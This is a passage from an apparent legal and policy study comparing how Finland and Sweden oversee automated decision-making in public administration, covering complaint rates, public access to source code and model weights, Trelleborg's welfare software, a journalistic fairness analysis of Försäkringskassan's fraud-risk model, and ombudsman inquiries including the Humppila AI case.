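The Finnish rules would have helped in some respects. Gothenburg would have had to write down how it measured distance, and a lawyer comparing that method with the school legislation would have had a good chance of noticing the discrepancy before launch. Each family could have demanded that a person review its case for free. But the reviewers would also have found the places taken, and no Finnish provision obliges an authority to redo a whole allocation because some families complain.

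### Errors that nobody reports

Complaints correct only the errors that people complain about. Suppose an authority makes a million automated decisions a year and 1 per cent of them are wrong:

- The number of wrong decisions is 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000.
- If 5 per cent of the people affected complain, the authority receives 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 justified complaints.
- Even if it accepts every one of them, 10,000 − 500 = 9,500 wrong decisions stand.

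If the reviewers wrongly reject two in five of the justified complaints, they correct 300 errors and leave 9,700 uncorrected. Better letters and a simpler complaint form would help, but even if 20 per cent complained, at least 8,000 errors would remain.

Preventing errors is usually more effective than relying on complaints. If testing and better data cut the error rate to 0.5 per cent, and the share of affected people who complained stayed at 5 per cent, 4,750 wrong decisions would remain. To get the same result through complaints alone, 52.5 per cent of the people affected would have to complain.

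The calculation also overstates how many errors complaints would reveal, because it assumes that every error harms the person concerned. People who receive too much have little reason to report it. If half of the 10,000 errors favoured the recipient, only 5,000 people would have a reason to complain, and at the same rate the authority would hear from 250 of them.

There are no well-known national statistics on how often people in Finland or Sweden challenge automated decisions, or how often they succeed. The Gothenburg school placements give a rough indication. If over 1,000 children were wrongly placed and about 700 stayed where they were, roughly three in ten ended up elsewhere, though the two figures come from different accounts and some families may have moved for other reasons. That is far more than the invented 5 per cent, as one would expect, because parents notice immediately when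 a child's school is on the wrong side of the river, while a wrong income figure in a benefit calculation is much easier to miss. Yet even in Gothenburg, where the mistakes were obvious and mattered a great deal to families, most seem to have gone uncorrected.

A single complaint can still uncover all the errors that share its cause. If the woman's request reveals that the software always picks the oldest salary report, the authority can search its records for everyone else with the same problem. In Finland, the authority must then deal with the fault, and it may reopen the other decisions on its own initiative for up to five years under sections 50 and 52 of the Administrative Procedure Act. It does not need consent to correct them in the applicants' favour. Because reopening is optional, people who never complained depend on the authority's willingness to do it. Swedish authorities must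 change obviously wrong decisions under section 38 of the Swedish Act without waiting for a complaint, but the Act does not require them to search for more.

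## What the public and journalists can see

The parent who took Gothenburg to court over school placements lost without ever seeing the code. Someone who has received one wrong decision can seldom show that a whole system is faulty. Journalists, researchers and trade unions can look across many cases, but they also need to find out what the software does. Finland requires authorities to publish some of this information without being asked, while Sweden relies on people to request documents.

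### Publishing and requesting

Section 28 e of Finland's Information Management Act requires an authority to publish its current deployment decisions on its website and to explain there how it uses automated decisions. This helps people who do not know that software decides their cases and so would not ask. Journalists and others who want to investigate can see from the list of underlying documents that the processing rules exist, and can request them under Finland's general openness act. The authority may withhold some information, such as business secrets or details that would defeat an inspection.

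Section 28 e covers only procedures that decide cases. If a Finnish agency uses software to choose whom to investigate, the section does not require it to publish anything about that software.

The Swedish right to request documents has no such limit. Anyone may ask for any official document, including contracts, test reports and emails about a risk-scoring system, and they normally do not have to say who they are or why they want it. If the authority refuses, the requester can appeal to an administrative court of appeal.

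No general Swedish law requires an authority to describe its decision software to the public. Authorities must keep a short guide to their registers and documents to help people search, but the guide need not explain how a program reaches its results. The requester has to guess what documents there are. If the authority has no plain-language description of the program, it does not have to write one for the requester. In Finland, chapter 6 a requires authorities to have a description.

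*Automatiserat beslutsfattande inom den offentliga förvaltningen* (Myrenius, 2020), a law thesis from Lund University, examines three ways to gain access to Swedish systems: public access, a party's right to see the material in their own case, and the GDPR. Even together, these do not always give access to algorithms and programs.

### Source code as an official document

Under Sweden's Freedom of the Press Act, a document is a text or picture, or a recording that people can read, hear or otherwise perceive only with technical aids. It is official if an authority holds it and has either received it or drawn it up. Source code, the text programmers write, fits the definition of a document fairly easily. Machine code, the instructions the computer runs, is harder for people to read but can still be a recording.

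In *Mål nr 3969-16* (2016), someone had asked the administrative court of appeal in Gothenburg for two printed pages of an executable file from the Windows operating system on its computers. The court made the printout and considered it an official document, but kept it secret to protect Microsoft's business. Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court (Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen) upheld the refusal in a single sentence of reasoning, so the case is weak authority on when a program counts as a document.

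Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court (Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen) held in *Mål nr 1485-24* (2024) that the Freedom of the Press Act did not oblige an administrative court of appeal to present source code from a case file as machine code. A man had asked the lower court to convert the code and show him the result on a screen. It refused because it did not have the necessary program, a compiler, and he replied that it could find a free one on the internet. According to the lower court's reasoning, reproduced in the Supreme Administrative Court's *HFD 2024 not. 35* (2024), it did not hold the compiled programs at all because a compiler was not a technical aid that it used itself.

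Even if code is an official document, Sweden's secrecy act may block its release. Four grounds matter most:

- Chapter 31, section 16 protects the business of companies that deal with the authority, if there is special reason to assume that disclosure would harm them. This was Microsoft's protection.
- Chapter 18, section 8 protects information that could reveal security measures for computer systems, if disclosure would defeat their purpose. Kammarrätten i Stockholm (2017) set out this ground in a case about reports of IT incidents.
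- Chapter 17, section 1 protects plans and preparations for inspections and other controls, if disclosure would defeat them.
- Chapter 26, section 1 protects personal information held by the social services.

An authority cannot withhold a whole document just because part of it is secret. In a 2019 procurement case, *Mål nr 2764-19*, Kammarrätten i Göteborg upheld the refusal to release an annex on prices and payment but sent the rest of the request back to the region that held the documents. For benefit software, an authority might have to release the rules for calculating income after removing passwords and names.

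The Finnish parliament has dealt with code more directly. *Transparency in algorithmic decision-making* (Ahonen and Erkkilä) describes how Finland's basic income experiment needed a random sample of 2,000 people. In 2016, the Constitutional Law Committee asked for legislation on the sampling and on publishing the program code, and Kela made its sampling code public. Two years later, the committee insisted that any such law specify which kind of code the authority must publish, because experts can read source code but machine code may make sense only to the people who wrote it. The 2023 reform instead required authorities to write out their rules in ordinary language.

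### Trelleborg's welfare software

The southern Swedish town of Trelleborg automated social assistance in 2017 on doubtful legal ground. It called the software Ernst and presented it as a digital co-worker. AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare* describes how the software worked.

New applicants met a caseworker in person. After that, they had to reapply every month, and the software could decide reapplications made online. It compared the income and expenses they entered with the previous month's and checked them against a database with information from seven agencies, including tax data and student loans. If the applicant's situation had changed significantly, it passed the application to a caseworker. The software handled about a third of reapplications. Decisions that could previously take two days took less than a minute.

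Simon Vinge, chief economist at Akademikerförbundet SSR, a union whose members include social workers, asked Trelleborg municipality in June 2018 how the software made decisions. He found the answers unsatisfactory and complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsman in September 2019. He then received some screenshots and a flow chart, but still did not know which parameters led to a refusal. The municipality maintained that it had provided everything it had been asked for.

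In autumn 2019, the journalist Freddi Ramel requested the source code. Trelleborg refused, arguing that the code was not an official document, and when Ramel appealed, it also argued that the code was a trade secret. The court rejected both arguments, and Ramel got the code. The outcome differed from the Windows case, probably because a town's rules for social assistance have much less commercial value than an operating system. The public also has a stronger interest in those rules, although only harm to the company matters under the secrecy provision.

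The code consisted of 136,000 lines in 127 files, which would fill 2,720 pages at 50 lines a page. Some files seemed to contain old rules that the software no longer used. The code also interacted with other programs, and nobody could interpret it with certainty without the data it processed. Readers could slowly work out the outline of a decision tree, but Vinge concluded that having the code made no difference unless the municipality explained it.

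The code also contained the names and personal identity numbers of about 250 people, apparently residents who had been in contact with the municipality about welfare. The data seems to have been there, visible to subcontractors, since 2017. After the ruling, journalists at the newspaper Dagens Samhälle made their own request, which Trelleborg forwarded to the Danish company that had supplied the software. The company sent the journalists the code with the personal data still in it. The openness rules did not require disclosing the names, because the secrecy of the social services would have justified deleting them. But without Ramel's request, the leak might have gone unnoticed for longer.

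Finnish processing rules would have been a better answer to Vinge's question than the code was. But they would not have revealed the personal data, and an outsider would still need the code, and preferably some test cases, to check whether the program followed its documentation.

### How reporters got data from Försäkringskassan

Trelleborg's software applied written rules to requests for assistance, while Försäkringskassan, Sweden's social insurance agency, used a trained machine-learning model to select people for investigation. The model had given applicants risk scores since at least 2013, according to Amnesty International. Applicants with the highest scores went to a special control department, which looked into suspected crime. A second type of investigation allowed for the possibility that the applicant had simply made a mistake.

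The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2024) and the daily paper Svenska Dagbladet published an investigation of the system in November 2024. The agency had immediately rejected Lighthouse's first request in October 2021. Over three years, the reporters sent dozens of requests and went to court twice. The agency would not disclose how many people the model had flagged or whether it had trained its models on random samples. To test how far the secrecy went, the reporters asked for figures the agency had already published in its annual reports. The agency refused, claiming they were confidential.

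The agency's argument that openness would help people cheat corresponds most closely to the secrecy ground for inspections and controls, which applies only if disclosure would defeat the purpose of the control. Figures published in an annual report cannot meet that condition.

Försäkringskassan refused to release the dataset, but the reporters requested and received it from Inspektionen för socialförsäkringen (ISF), which supervises social insurance. ISF had the data because it had examined one of the models in 2018. Its report concluded that the model did not treat applicants equally, a finding that Försäkringskassan rejected. In Sweden, each authority assesses the requests it receives, so someone refused by one authority can ask another that holds the same data.

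The data concerned temporary parental benefit, which is for parents of sick children. It covered 6,129 people the agency had investigated in 2017 and included the outcome of each investigation. The model had selected 5,082 of them. The other 1,047 were a random sample, which could be used to estimate how common mistakes were among all applicants. Lighthouse Reports published the data and analysis.

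### What the fairness measures showed

There is no single statistical definition of a fair selection. Lighthouse used six, which compare groups in different ways. Three of the main calculations are:

- selection rate = people flagged ÷ all applicants in the group
- false positive rate = people flagged without a mistake ÷ all applicants in the group without a mistake
- precision = people flagged with a mistake ÷ all people flagged in the group

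The first shows who gets investigated, and the second shows the risk for someone who has done nothing wrong. Precision, which tends to matter most to the agency, shows how often the model is right when it flags someone.

| Comparison | Selection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | women over 1.5 times as high | women over 1.7 times as high | men 1.08 times as high |
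| Foreign and Swedish background | foreign background almost 2.5 times as high | foreign background 2.4 times as high | foreign background 1.20 times as high |
| Without and with a university degree | without a degree over 3.3 times as high | without a degree over 3 times as high | without a degree 1.19 times as high |
| Income below and above the median | below the median almost 3 times as high | below the median over 3 times as high | below the median 1.09 times as high |

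The case is clearest for women. In the random sample, they did not make more mistakes than men, but the model selected them more often and was right about them slightly less often. None of the three measures justifies the difference in selection.

Lighthouse also compared each group's share of the people flagged with its share of the people who had made mistakes in the random sample. Women and people with a foreign background, a low income or no degree all had a larger share of the flags than of the mistakes. The last three groups are more complicated because the model was more precise for them, so an agency could argue that it was right to focus on them.

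An invented example shows how a model can be equally precise for two groups and still put far more innocent people in one of them under investigation:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants with a mistake | 300 | 100 |
| Flagged, with a mistake | 50 | 15 |
| Flagged, without a mistake | 50 | 15 |
| Precision | 50 ÷ 100 = 50% | 15 ÷ 30 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 50 ÷ 700 = 7.1% | 15 ÷ 900 = 1.7% |

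People in group A who have made no mistake are more than four times as likely to be flagged as people in group B who have made none. When groups make mistakes at different rates, a system generally can't have both equal precision and equal false positive rates across them, so the agency has to choose which inequality to accept.

Försäkringskassan made its choice in an internal procedure for equal treatment, which the reporters obtained through a document request. The agency first compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model selects. The group fails if its share has doubled or halved, or has changed by more than 30 percentage points. Only groups that fail go on to a second comparison, between the group's share of the people flagged and its share of the people flagged correctly. If these differ by more than 10 percentage points, the group fails again,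 and the legal department decides whether the agency can use the model anyway.

In the invented example, group B makes up 50 per cent of applicants but only 23 per cent of those flagged, so it fails the first step. It passes the second because it also makes up 23 per cent of those flagged correctly. Group A passes the first step because its share rises by 27 points. The agency would therefore accept the model without adjusting it.

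The real data gave much the same result. People with higher education failed the first step because their share had halved, but every group passed the second. Men made up about 44 per cent of the random sample, so the first step would let their share fall to just over 22 per cent, at which point the model would select about three and a half women for every man. The procedure also does not check combinations of characteristics, such as women with a foreign background.

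The investigation has limits. The data is from 2017, and the reporters never got the model or the list of variables it used, so they could not say why the differences arose. They also assumed that the model had scored all 977,730 applicants that year. It selected only about half a per cent of them, so any one person's chance of being selected was small even in the groups it selected most often. Lighthouse could not study combinations of characteristics, because ISF had supplied a separate version of the data for each characteristic.

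### The agency's reply

Försäkringskassan did not dispute the new analysis. It defended the models as more accurate than random selection and said that being selected for investigation is no disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. But investigations could delay payments, and some parents were left without money for basic expenses. The agency would also have had little reason to create a procedure for equal treatment if selection harmed nobody. When asked why it had one, it said only that this was "appropriate".

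Anders Viseth, who oversees the agency's fraud algorithm, did not think it needed to be more open. Keeping some details secret is reasonable, because if parents knew that the model reacted to claims for certain weekdays, a few might claim for other days. That reason does not apply to results by sex or background, since people cannot change where their parents were born to avoid an investigation. ISF had already published such results without any known damage to the controls.

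The agency also used the scale of fraud to justify secrecy. It estimated that it wrongly paid out 1.3 billion kronor a year in temporary parental benefit, and that parents had intentionally claimed 800 million of this. According to Lighthouse, the agency did not establish intent in the sample behind this estimate, but treated two or more wrongly paid days in an application as fraud. On that definition, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes were fraudulent, compared with just over 6 per cent if the threshold had been four days. The agency refused to explain why it had chosen two, again saying that an explanation might help fraudsters.

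Court outcomes give only a rough indication of fraud because intent is hard to prove. The agency investigated 5,520 suspected cases involving this benefit in 2022 and referred 1,686 to the police. In 2023, prosecutors reported outcomes in 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains.

### After the investigation

Sweden's data protection authority, Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten (IMY), opened an inspection in June 2025. In its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), IMY cited the Lighthouse article and asked Försäkringskassan what personal data it used, whose data it was and whether it had assessed the effects on data protection. More precise questions about legality were to follow.

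Försäkringskassan answered on 5 September that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), dated 18 November, closed the case because the processing IMY had meant to examine had ended, so it did not rule on whether the model had been lawful during the years when it selected people for investigation. Closing the case may be a sensible use of an inspector's time, but it lets an agency avoid a ruling by withdrawing a system before the case is decided.

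In Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, a Försäkringskassan spokesperson said that the agency had stopped using the model so that it could assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act. The agency did not plan to resume using it because employers now report absences, which it expected to make its checks fairly accurate. If a parent claims benefit for a day when the employer reported no absence, the agency can see the contradiction without a risk score.

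Försäkringskassan still uses risk scoring. *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete*, its March 2026 report to the government, describes risk profiles as an integrated part of its work. One profile for sickness benefit compares payments with employers' monthly reports. A pilot project combines risk-based selection with network analysis to find a small group that the agency believes is behind most deliberate wrong payments. According to the agency, the pilot has led to larger repayment claims and more police reports than its ordinary tips have.

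In the same report, the agency promises to carry out a discrimination assessment before it starts using any AI system that could discriminate, and to be more open about how and when it uses AI. It does not promise to publish the assessments. The agency also supports several proposals from a government inquiry that would let it use more data to find wrong payments. In its *Remissvar över betänkandet Ett datalyft mot fel, fusk och frånvaro*, Sweden's human rights institute (Institutet för mänskliga rättigheter) welcomed better data handling at the agency but warned of poor transparency and discriminatory outcomes.

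### The inquiry of September 2026

On 3 September 2026, the Swedish government appointed an inquiry into how the principle of public access applies when authorities use AI. Its terms of reference, Regeringen's *En analys av tillämpningen av offentlighetsprincipen vid myndigheters användning av artificiell intelligens* (2026), have the number dir. 2026:116. The inquiry has to:

- describe how authorities use AI, including tools in external cloud services;
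- analyse how far the recordings that these tools generate or store are official documents;
- explain how the use of AI and cloud services affects the public's access to official documents;
- forecast how this use may develop and what it will mean for access.

The inquiry must report by 15 November 2027. The government says that there are no guiding court rulings on how authorities' use of AI relates to public access, and that uncertainty may slow adoption. It wants Sweden to be the best in the world at using AI in public administration, and it asked the inquiry whether current law makes that unnecessarily difficult. The directive does not cover whether authorities should have to publish descriptions of their systems, as they do in Finland. The investigator must consult Försäkringskassan and several other authorities, but the directive does not mention journalists or their organisations.

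### Prompts, outputs and model weights

The material that a large language model uses and produces often lacks one or more features of a paper letter, which has a sender, a date and a fixed text, and which an official can file.

Under Swedish law, a document that an authority draws up generally becomes official when the authority sends it out, finishes the case or otherwise completes the document. Notes and drafts may never become official. A prompt, the instruction an official types into the tool, resembles a note to oneself, but with an external tool it also leaves the authority's computers. The law makes an exception for material sent to someone who only handles its technical processing or storage for the authority. In a 2024 case about the National Audit Office, the Supreme Administrative Court applied this exception to a draft that colleagues were writing together in an external cloud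 service, so the draft did not become official when it reached the cloud.

It is less clear whether the exception covers a language model. Unlike a storage service, which returns the file it received, a language model writes something new. If the supplier also keeps the prompts to improve its product, it is no longer acting only on the authority's behalf.

The same problem arises with the text a tool sends back. Suppose an official asks an external tool to summarise a complaint. If the summary counts as received from the supplier, it may be an official document at once. If it counts as the official's own draft, it may not become official until the case closes, and perhaps not even then. Public access could therefore depend on whom the law regards as the author. The official may also close the window without saving the summary, and the same prompt may produce a different text the next day.

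AI tools could also widen public access. Under Swedish law, a compilation of data counts as a document held by the authority if staff can produce it with routine measures, subject to limits on personal data. Suppose a journalist asks for a list of every refusal in which the applicant mentioned illness. If staff had to read 20,000 letters to make the list, the authority could turn down the request because the list does not exist. If a tool can search the letters in minutes, the work may become routine, and the list would then count as an official document. The Swedish government (Regeringen) raised this possibility when it asked whether new technology turns material that was not previously an official document into one.

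Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to calculate its output. A file of weights on an authority's own server fits the legal definition of a recording at least as well as the Windows program did. But a printout would be useless, because even an expert cannot tell from the numbers which applicants the model would flag. The requester would need to run the model. The 2024 ruling on compilers suggests that an authority does not have to convert material for a requester with tools it does not use. However, an authority that runs the model every day already uses the necessary tool, so a requester could argue that it should show what the model does with a given input. No Swedish precedent has settled this.

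The secrecy grounds would also apply. The weights may be the supplier's most valuable asset, and a fraud-control model may reveal what the agency looks for. Some models also reproduce personal data from their training material, and an official cannot black out a name in a file of weights the way they can in a letter. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, the authority probably holds no weights. Requesters would then have to rely on ordinary documents, such as the contract, the instructions to staff and any test results. Neither country's general administrative law requires an authority to generate test results for a trained model that only selects or advises.

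## Ombudsmen as a check on automation

An ombudsman can obtain more information than a journalist, because secrecy rules that block a document request do not normally block an ombudsman's inquiry, and the authority must explain its system as well as hand over its files. An ombudsman's findings are not binding, but in Finland they helped to produce the 2023 statute. Sweden has had an ombudsman for over a century longer than Finland but has not passed a comparable law.

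### How an inquiry works

The constitution and the Parliamentary Ombudsman Act set the rules for the Finnish office, and the Parliamentary Ombudsman of Finland's *Summary of the Annual Report 2019* (2020) reprints them in English. Anyone who thinks an authority has acted unlawfully or neglected a duty may complain in writing. The complainant need not be the person affected, so a trade union or a researcher can complain about a system that has never been used to make a decision about them. The Ombudsman investigates if there is reason to suspect a breach, or if an inquiry seems warranted for another reason, but normally does not investigate matters more than two years old. The Ombudsman can also open a case without a complaint.

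Authorities must supply the information the Ombudsman needs. During an inspection, the Ombudsman's staff may enter the authority's premises and access its information systems. The Ombudsman can also order a police inquiry or a criminal investigation to clarify the facts. Before criticising anyone, the Ombudsman must let them respond.

A case can end in several ways:

- an opinion on what the law or good administration requires;
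- a reprimand, if someone has broken the law but criminal charges or disciplinary proceedings are unwarranted;
- a recommendation that the authority correct an error;
- a recommendation that the Government amend defective legislation;
- a prosecution.

The Swedish Parliamentary Ombudsman works in much the same way. Authorities and their employees must provide the information the ombudsman asks for, and the ombudsman can criticise them, prosecute an official or report one for disciplinary action.

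Authorities usually follow the criticism, partly because prosecution remains possible. An official who continues a practice after an ombudsman has called it unlawful can hardly claim ignorance later. Finland's Ombudsman also reports to parliament every year on defects in the law, so a ministry that ignores a recommendation may have to explain itself to the parliament that votes on its budget. Finnish courts do not hear appeals against the Ombudsman's opinions, except that someone whose reprimand implies criminal guilt can demand within 30 days that a court decide whether they are guilty.

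### The Finnish tax ruling

The tax case began with complaints about errors in individual assessments, and some of the errors had affected thousands of taxpayers. In 2018 Deputy-Ombudsman Maija Sakslin, who handled tax matters at the Finnish Ombudsman's office (Eduskunnan oikeusasiamies, 2022), began to examine the automated procedure behind the errors. She asked the Tax Administration what the procedure's legal basis was and how it safeguarded taxpayers' legal protection, good administration and the accountability of officials.

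Sakslin's decision of 20 November 2019 centred on the procedure's lack of a legal basis. Finland's constitution requires an act of parliament for any use of public power and for the rules that determine people's rights and duties. Tax legislation set how much people owed, but no act regulated how software could issue the assessments. She therefore held the whole procedure unlawful, including the millions of assessments in which the amount was correct. She also regretted that the agency had automated so widely without properly examining whether it needed legislation.

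She also found that such legislation would have to show how an authority selects cases for automation and preserve the personal accountability of officials, who had no part in a fully automated assessment. According to *Automaattiseen päätöksentekoon liittyvät yleislainsäädännön sääntelytarpeet* (2020), a preliminary study by the Ministry of Justice, she held that people must be able to get the algorithm in a form they understand, and that the law must therefore define precisely what "algorithm" means. In her view, it also had to ensure good administration and legal protection in automated decisions. She added that automated tax decisions had legal or similarly significant effects under the GDPR, so the legislation would have to meet the regulation's requirements.

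The Tax Administration was also criticised that autumn for leaving most calls to its telephone service unanswered. A taxpayer who could not understand an automated assessment might therefore have been unable to reach an official who could explain it.

The Tax Administration's software kept running after the ruling. An ombudsman cannot order an agency to switch off a system, and the agency could not have replaced the software with officials, so following the ruling meant waiting for parliament to change the law. In *Lausunto asiassa Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle automaattista päätöksentekoa verotus- ja tulliasioissa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (2022), an expert told parliament that the tax authorities' automation had still been running without the legislative support it needed. The new law took effect almost three and a half years after the ruling. At the 14.5 million automated decisions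 a year that Mattfolk counted, that makes about 50 million decisions (14.5 million × 3.4) under a procedure the ombudsman had found unlawful.

### Four bills and one committee

Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee had already blocked the easier solution of writing a separate clause for each agency. The Ministry's study compares the clauses in four bills that would have allowed automated decisions.

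| Agency and year of the bill | When software could have decided | What the committee required |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish Immigration Service, 2018 | Always, unless the nature or extent of the case, equal treatment, a child's interests or another special reason required otherwise | More precise grounds for selecting cases |
| Patient Insurance Centre, 2018 | Whenever the nature and extent of the case, the act itself and good administration made it possible | More precise grounds for selecting cases |
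| Kela, 2018 | Whenever the nature and extent of the case and good administration made it possible | More precise grounds for selecting cases |
| Finnish Immigration Service, 2019 | Whenever the agency could decide without hearing the person | Only the granting of claims that concern no other party, or a definition of the other cases that involve no discretion |

The first three clauses came close to letting an agency automate whatever it thought suitable. The more careful 2019 bill would have required the Immigration Service to publish the algorithm that led to the final decision, and made its director general responsible for both the procedure and each automated decision. But one ground for deciding without a hearing is that a hearing is "manifestly unnecessary", which requires judgement, and the committee refused to let such an open phrase mark the limit of automation. It also insisted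 that automation must not make the constitutional rules on official accountability meaningless, which making the director general responsible for every automated decision might well have done.

In its opinion on the 2019 bill, the committee told the government to stop proposing agency-by-agency rules on automation and to find out without delay what general legislation was needed. The committee's opinions carry more weight than an ombudsman's, because parliament in practice follows them when it decides whether a bill can pass as an ordinary law. Kela and the Immigration Service could no longer expect their own rules, so agencies that depended on automation now had a reason to want a general law, as it was the only way to get a secure legal basis.

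### The Chancellor of Justice and Kela

The Chancellor of Justice, the overseer appointed by the executive, opened an inquiry into Kela on his own initiative in September 2019. He asked the agency to list the benefit decisions it made automatically or with automated support. His ruling of 20 April 2021 reached the same result as the tax decision. *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (Suomen hallitus, 2022), the Finnish text of the bill for the general law, summarises his findings that some of Kela's decisions rested solely on automated processing, that at least some of these fell under Article 22 of the GDPR, and that Kela lacked the legal basis that both the constitution and the GDPR required.

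The Chancellor saw the gap as a problem for the wider development and digitalisation of public administration. He expected the general law then being prepared to solve many of the difficulties, but not necessarily all of Kela's. This is probably because many benefits depend on health information, and the GDPR sets stricter conditions for automated decisions that use it.

In another of the Chancellor's cases, an employment office's software issued an official statement on a person's right to unemployment benefit, although the person was not an unemployed jobseeker and had not applied for any benefit. The statement did no legal harm, but the Chancellor found that the office should not have issued it. He urged the agency responsible for the customer system to assess whether its automatic statements were appropriate.

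### From criticism to statute

The Ministry of Justice published its preliminary study on 14 February 2020, less than three months after the tax ruling. The committee had demanded the study, so the ruling was not the only cause. The committee blocked the use of separate clauses, and the ruling made it hard to leave things as they were. The Chancellor of Justice, who had found a system unlawful, also examined the bill meant to fix the problem before the Government sent it to parliament.

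Sakslin also commented on the draft law in her office's statement, *Lausuntopyyntö luonnoksesta hallituksen esitykseksi eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (Eduskunnan oikeusasiamiehen kanslia, 2022). She called the proposals a significant improvement but warned against making officials put their names to decisions a machine had made. She preferred clear duties for the people who design and run the system. She wrote that recent prosecutions had shown that courts may be unable to hold anyone responsible if an organisation describes its roles vaguely, and gave the fashionable title "process owner" as an example. The named roles in chapter 6 a address that concern.

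Her other proposals had mixed success. She agreed with excluding machine learning, but thought that the bare term "processing rules" was not enough to exclude it, and asked for a definition and for wording that made the rules unchanging. The Act now contains a definition. She also doubted that people never need legal protection when an authority grants their claims, but the exception for granted claims became law. She thought anyone should be able to verify from public sources that an authority's processing is lawful. Parliament did not go that far, and people usually have to request the processing rules.

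### Why Sweden got no such law

The Swedish Parliamentary Ombudsman has issued no well-known ruling on automation as such. The clearest case concerns the jobseeker whose reports were missing from the Public Employment Service's system. The ombudsman may not have prompted the agency's later practice of sending a letter before any interim sanction, because the agency's own review had already found a high error rate.

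Simon Vinge's complaint about Trelleborg's welfare software also had a modest effect, because he still got only a partial answer. The source code was released after a court ruling, which the municipality had to obey.

The two countries differ mainly because an ombudsman judges conduct against the law in force. When Sakslin asked the Finnish Tax Administration for the legal basis for its automated decisions, there was none, and only parliament could supply one. From July 2018, a Swedish agency could cite section 28 of the Administrative Procedure Act. The ombudsman could then criticise only how the agency had handled a case, for instance if it had lost a report or given poor reasons, and the agency could correct such faults itself.

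Sweden's constitution also has no equivalent of the Finnish rule on the personal accountability of officials, so moving decisions to software did not raise the same constitutional problem. Sweden has no parliamentary committee whose opinions routinely settle whether a bill may pass as an ordinary law. Its Council on Legislation, in which senior judges examine important bills, only gives advice. The 2020 audit found weak checks across several agencies, but its recommendations concerned how the agencies worked, and the government could treat them as a matter of management.

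Section 28 thus protected Swedish agencies from the criticism that forced Finland to legislate. As a result, nobody in Sweden had to write down how the agencies should test software or who should look for its errors.

### The Humppila inquiry

In September 2026 the newspaper Helsingin Sanomat reported that Humppila, a municipality of about 2,000 people in southern Finland, had replaced the work of two directors with AI. According to Maaseudun Tulevaisuus' *Humppila korvasi kaksi johtajavirkaa tekoälyllä* (2026), the council saved 150,000 euros by abolishing the posts of administrative director and technical director, as the new municipal manager, Minna Ylikännö, had proposed. Ylikännö said that the directors' tasks were now done with the help of AI, and that she had used it to write new annexes to the municipality's administrative rules in a day. After the article appeared, the municipality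 stated that its main aim was to secure services for residents, not to use more AI.

Deputy-Ombudsman Susanna Lindroos-Hovinheimo opened an inquiry on her own initiative about a week later. She is asking:

- what tasks the municipality has given to AI;
- how it ensures that decisions are lawful and that it handles cases properly;
- how the use of AI affects the authority's responsibilities.

Demokraatti reported that the inquiry is not based on a suspicion of misconduct. Lindroos-Hovinheimo has said that she finds the new uses of AI in public administration interesting, and that they may make it more efficient but also raise significant legal questions. No outcome had been reported by early December 2026.

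Using AI to draft annexes is not automated decision-making, because a person reads the text and the council adopts it. A municipality's administrative rules also determine which official may make which decisions, and software cannot hold these powers. When a post is abolished, its powers must pass to another person, who is then responsible for the decisions. If the manager took over two directors' powers, the practical question would be whether one person would have time to check everything the AI drafts.

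In *Humppilan oppitunti*, a blog post for the business federation EK, Torvelainen praised Humppila for acting where others only talk, and argued that a lack of courage limits the use of AI more than technology does. EK called for its constitutional amendment the following month. Lindroos-Hovinheimo's decision could therefore influence the debate on that proposal, particularly if she finds that existing law already allows what Humppila does.

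### Speed, expertise and complaints

The Finnish office reported that it processed individual complaints within a year in 2019. Inquiries into whole systems take longer and often start late. The Chancellor's inquiry into Kela took 19 months, and the 2019 ruling on the Tax Administration's procedure came some 14 years after the agency began phasing it in. In the meantime, an agency can build more of its work around the software, which makes it harder to do without.

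The overseers have many other duties. Finland's Ombudsman and two deputies supervise courts, prisons, hospitals, care homes, the armed forces and every other authority. The office's report for 2019 lists ten key problems in fundamental and human rights, among them the treatment of older people, child welfare and prison conditions. Automation is not on the list, although the tax ruling dates from that year. It was reasonable to put neglected patients ahead of benefit software, but the list shows how many problems compete for the attention of a few people. A 2022 act on the division of work assigns oversight of the development and maintenance of automated systems mainly to the Chancellor of Justice, but the Ombudsman can still act on them.

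Lawyers prepare and decide most of the ombudsmen's cases. Their legal expertise was enough for the tax ruling, since establishing that an act of parliament is missing does not require reading code. Sakslin's 2022 statement offers a way around the lack of technical expertise. Under it, authorities should not use systems whose operating principles they cannot readily explain, or whose chains of reasoning people cannot understand. The authority then has to explain its system, and failing to do so counts against it.

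This approach is weaker when the explanation is clear but wrong. If an agency describes its rules correctly but the program departs from them in one case in a thousand, a lawyer will not find the error by reading the description. Someone would have to run test cases. The Ombudsman can access an authority's systems during an inspection, but the law does not require the office to have staff who can test them. In 2022 the office did not use automated decisions or a chatbot itself, so it could not gain experience that way.

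The office can at least comment on draft legislation before a system exists. *Luonnos hallituksen esitykseksi digipalvelulain 6 a §:n muuttamisesta (tekoäly neuvonnassa)* (Eduskunnan oikeusasiamiehen kanslia, 2026) is its statement on a draft law that would let authorities use AI more widely to advise people online. Sakslin had insisted, on the earlier rules for chatbots, that people must always have easy access to advice from a human.

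Complaints to an ombudsman miss overpayments for the same reason that requests for rectification do, and people cannot complain about a risk score they do not know about. The two-year limit also rules out a complaint about a software fault from 2026 that a claimant discovers in 2029, unless there is a special reason to investigate.

Own-initiative inquiries can fill the gap, as in the Kela and Humppila cases, but the overseer first has to learn of the problem. In the Humppila case, the overseer learned of it from a newspaper article. The municipality had spoken openly about its use of the tools, and an authority that introduced the same tools quietly might not have attracted an inquiry.

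## Where the rules stop: decision support, risk scoring and trained models

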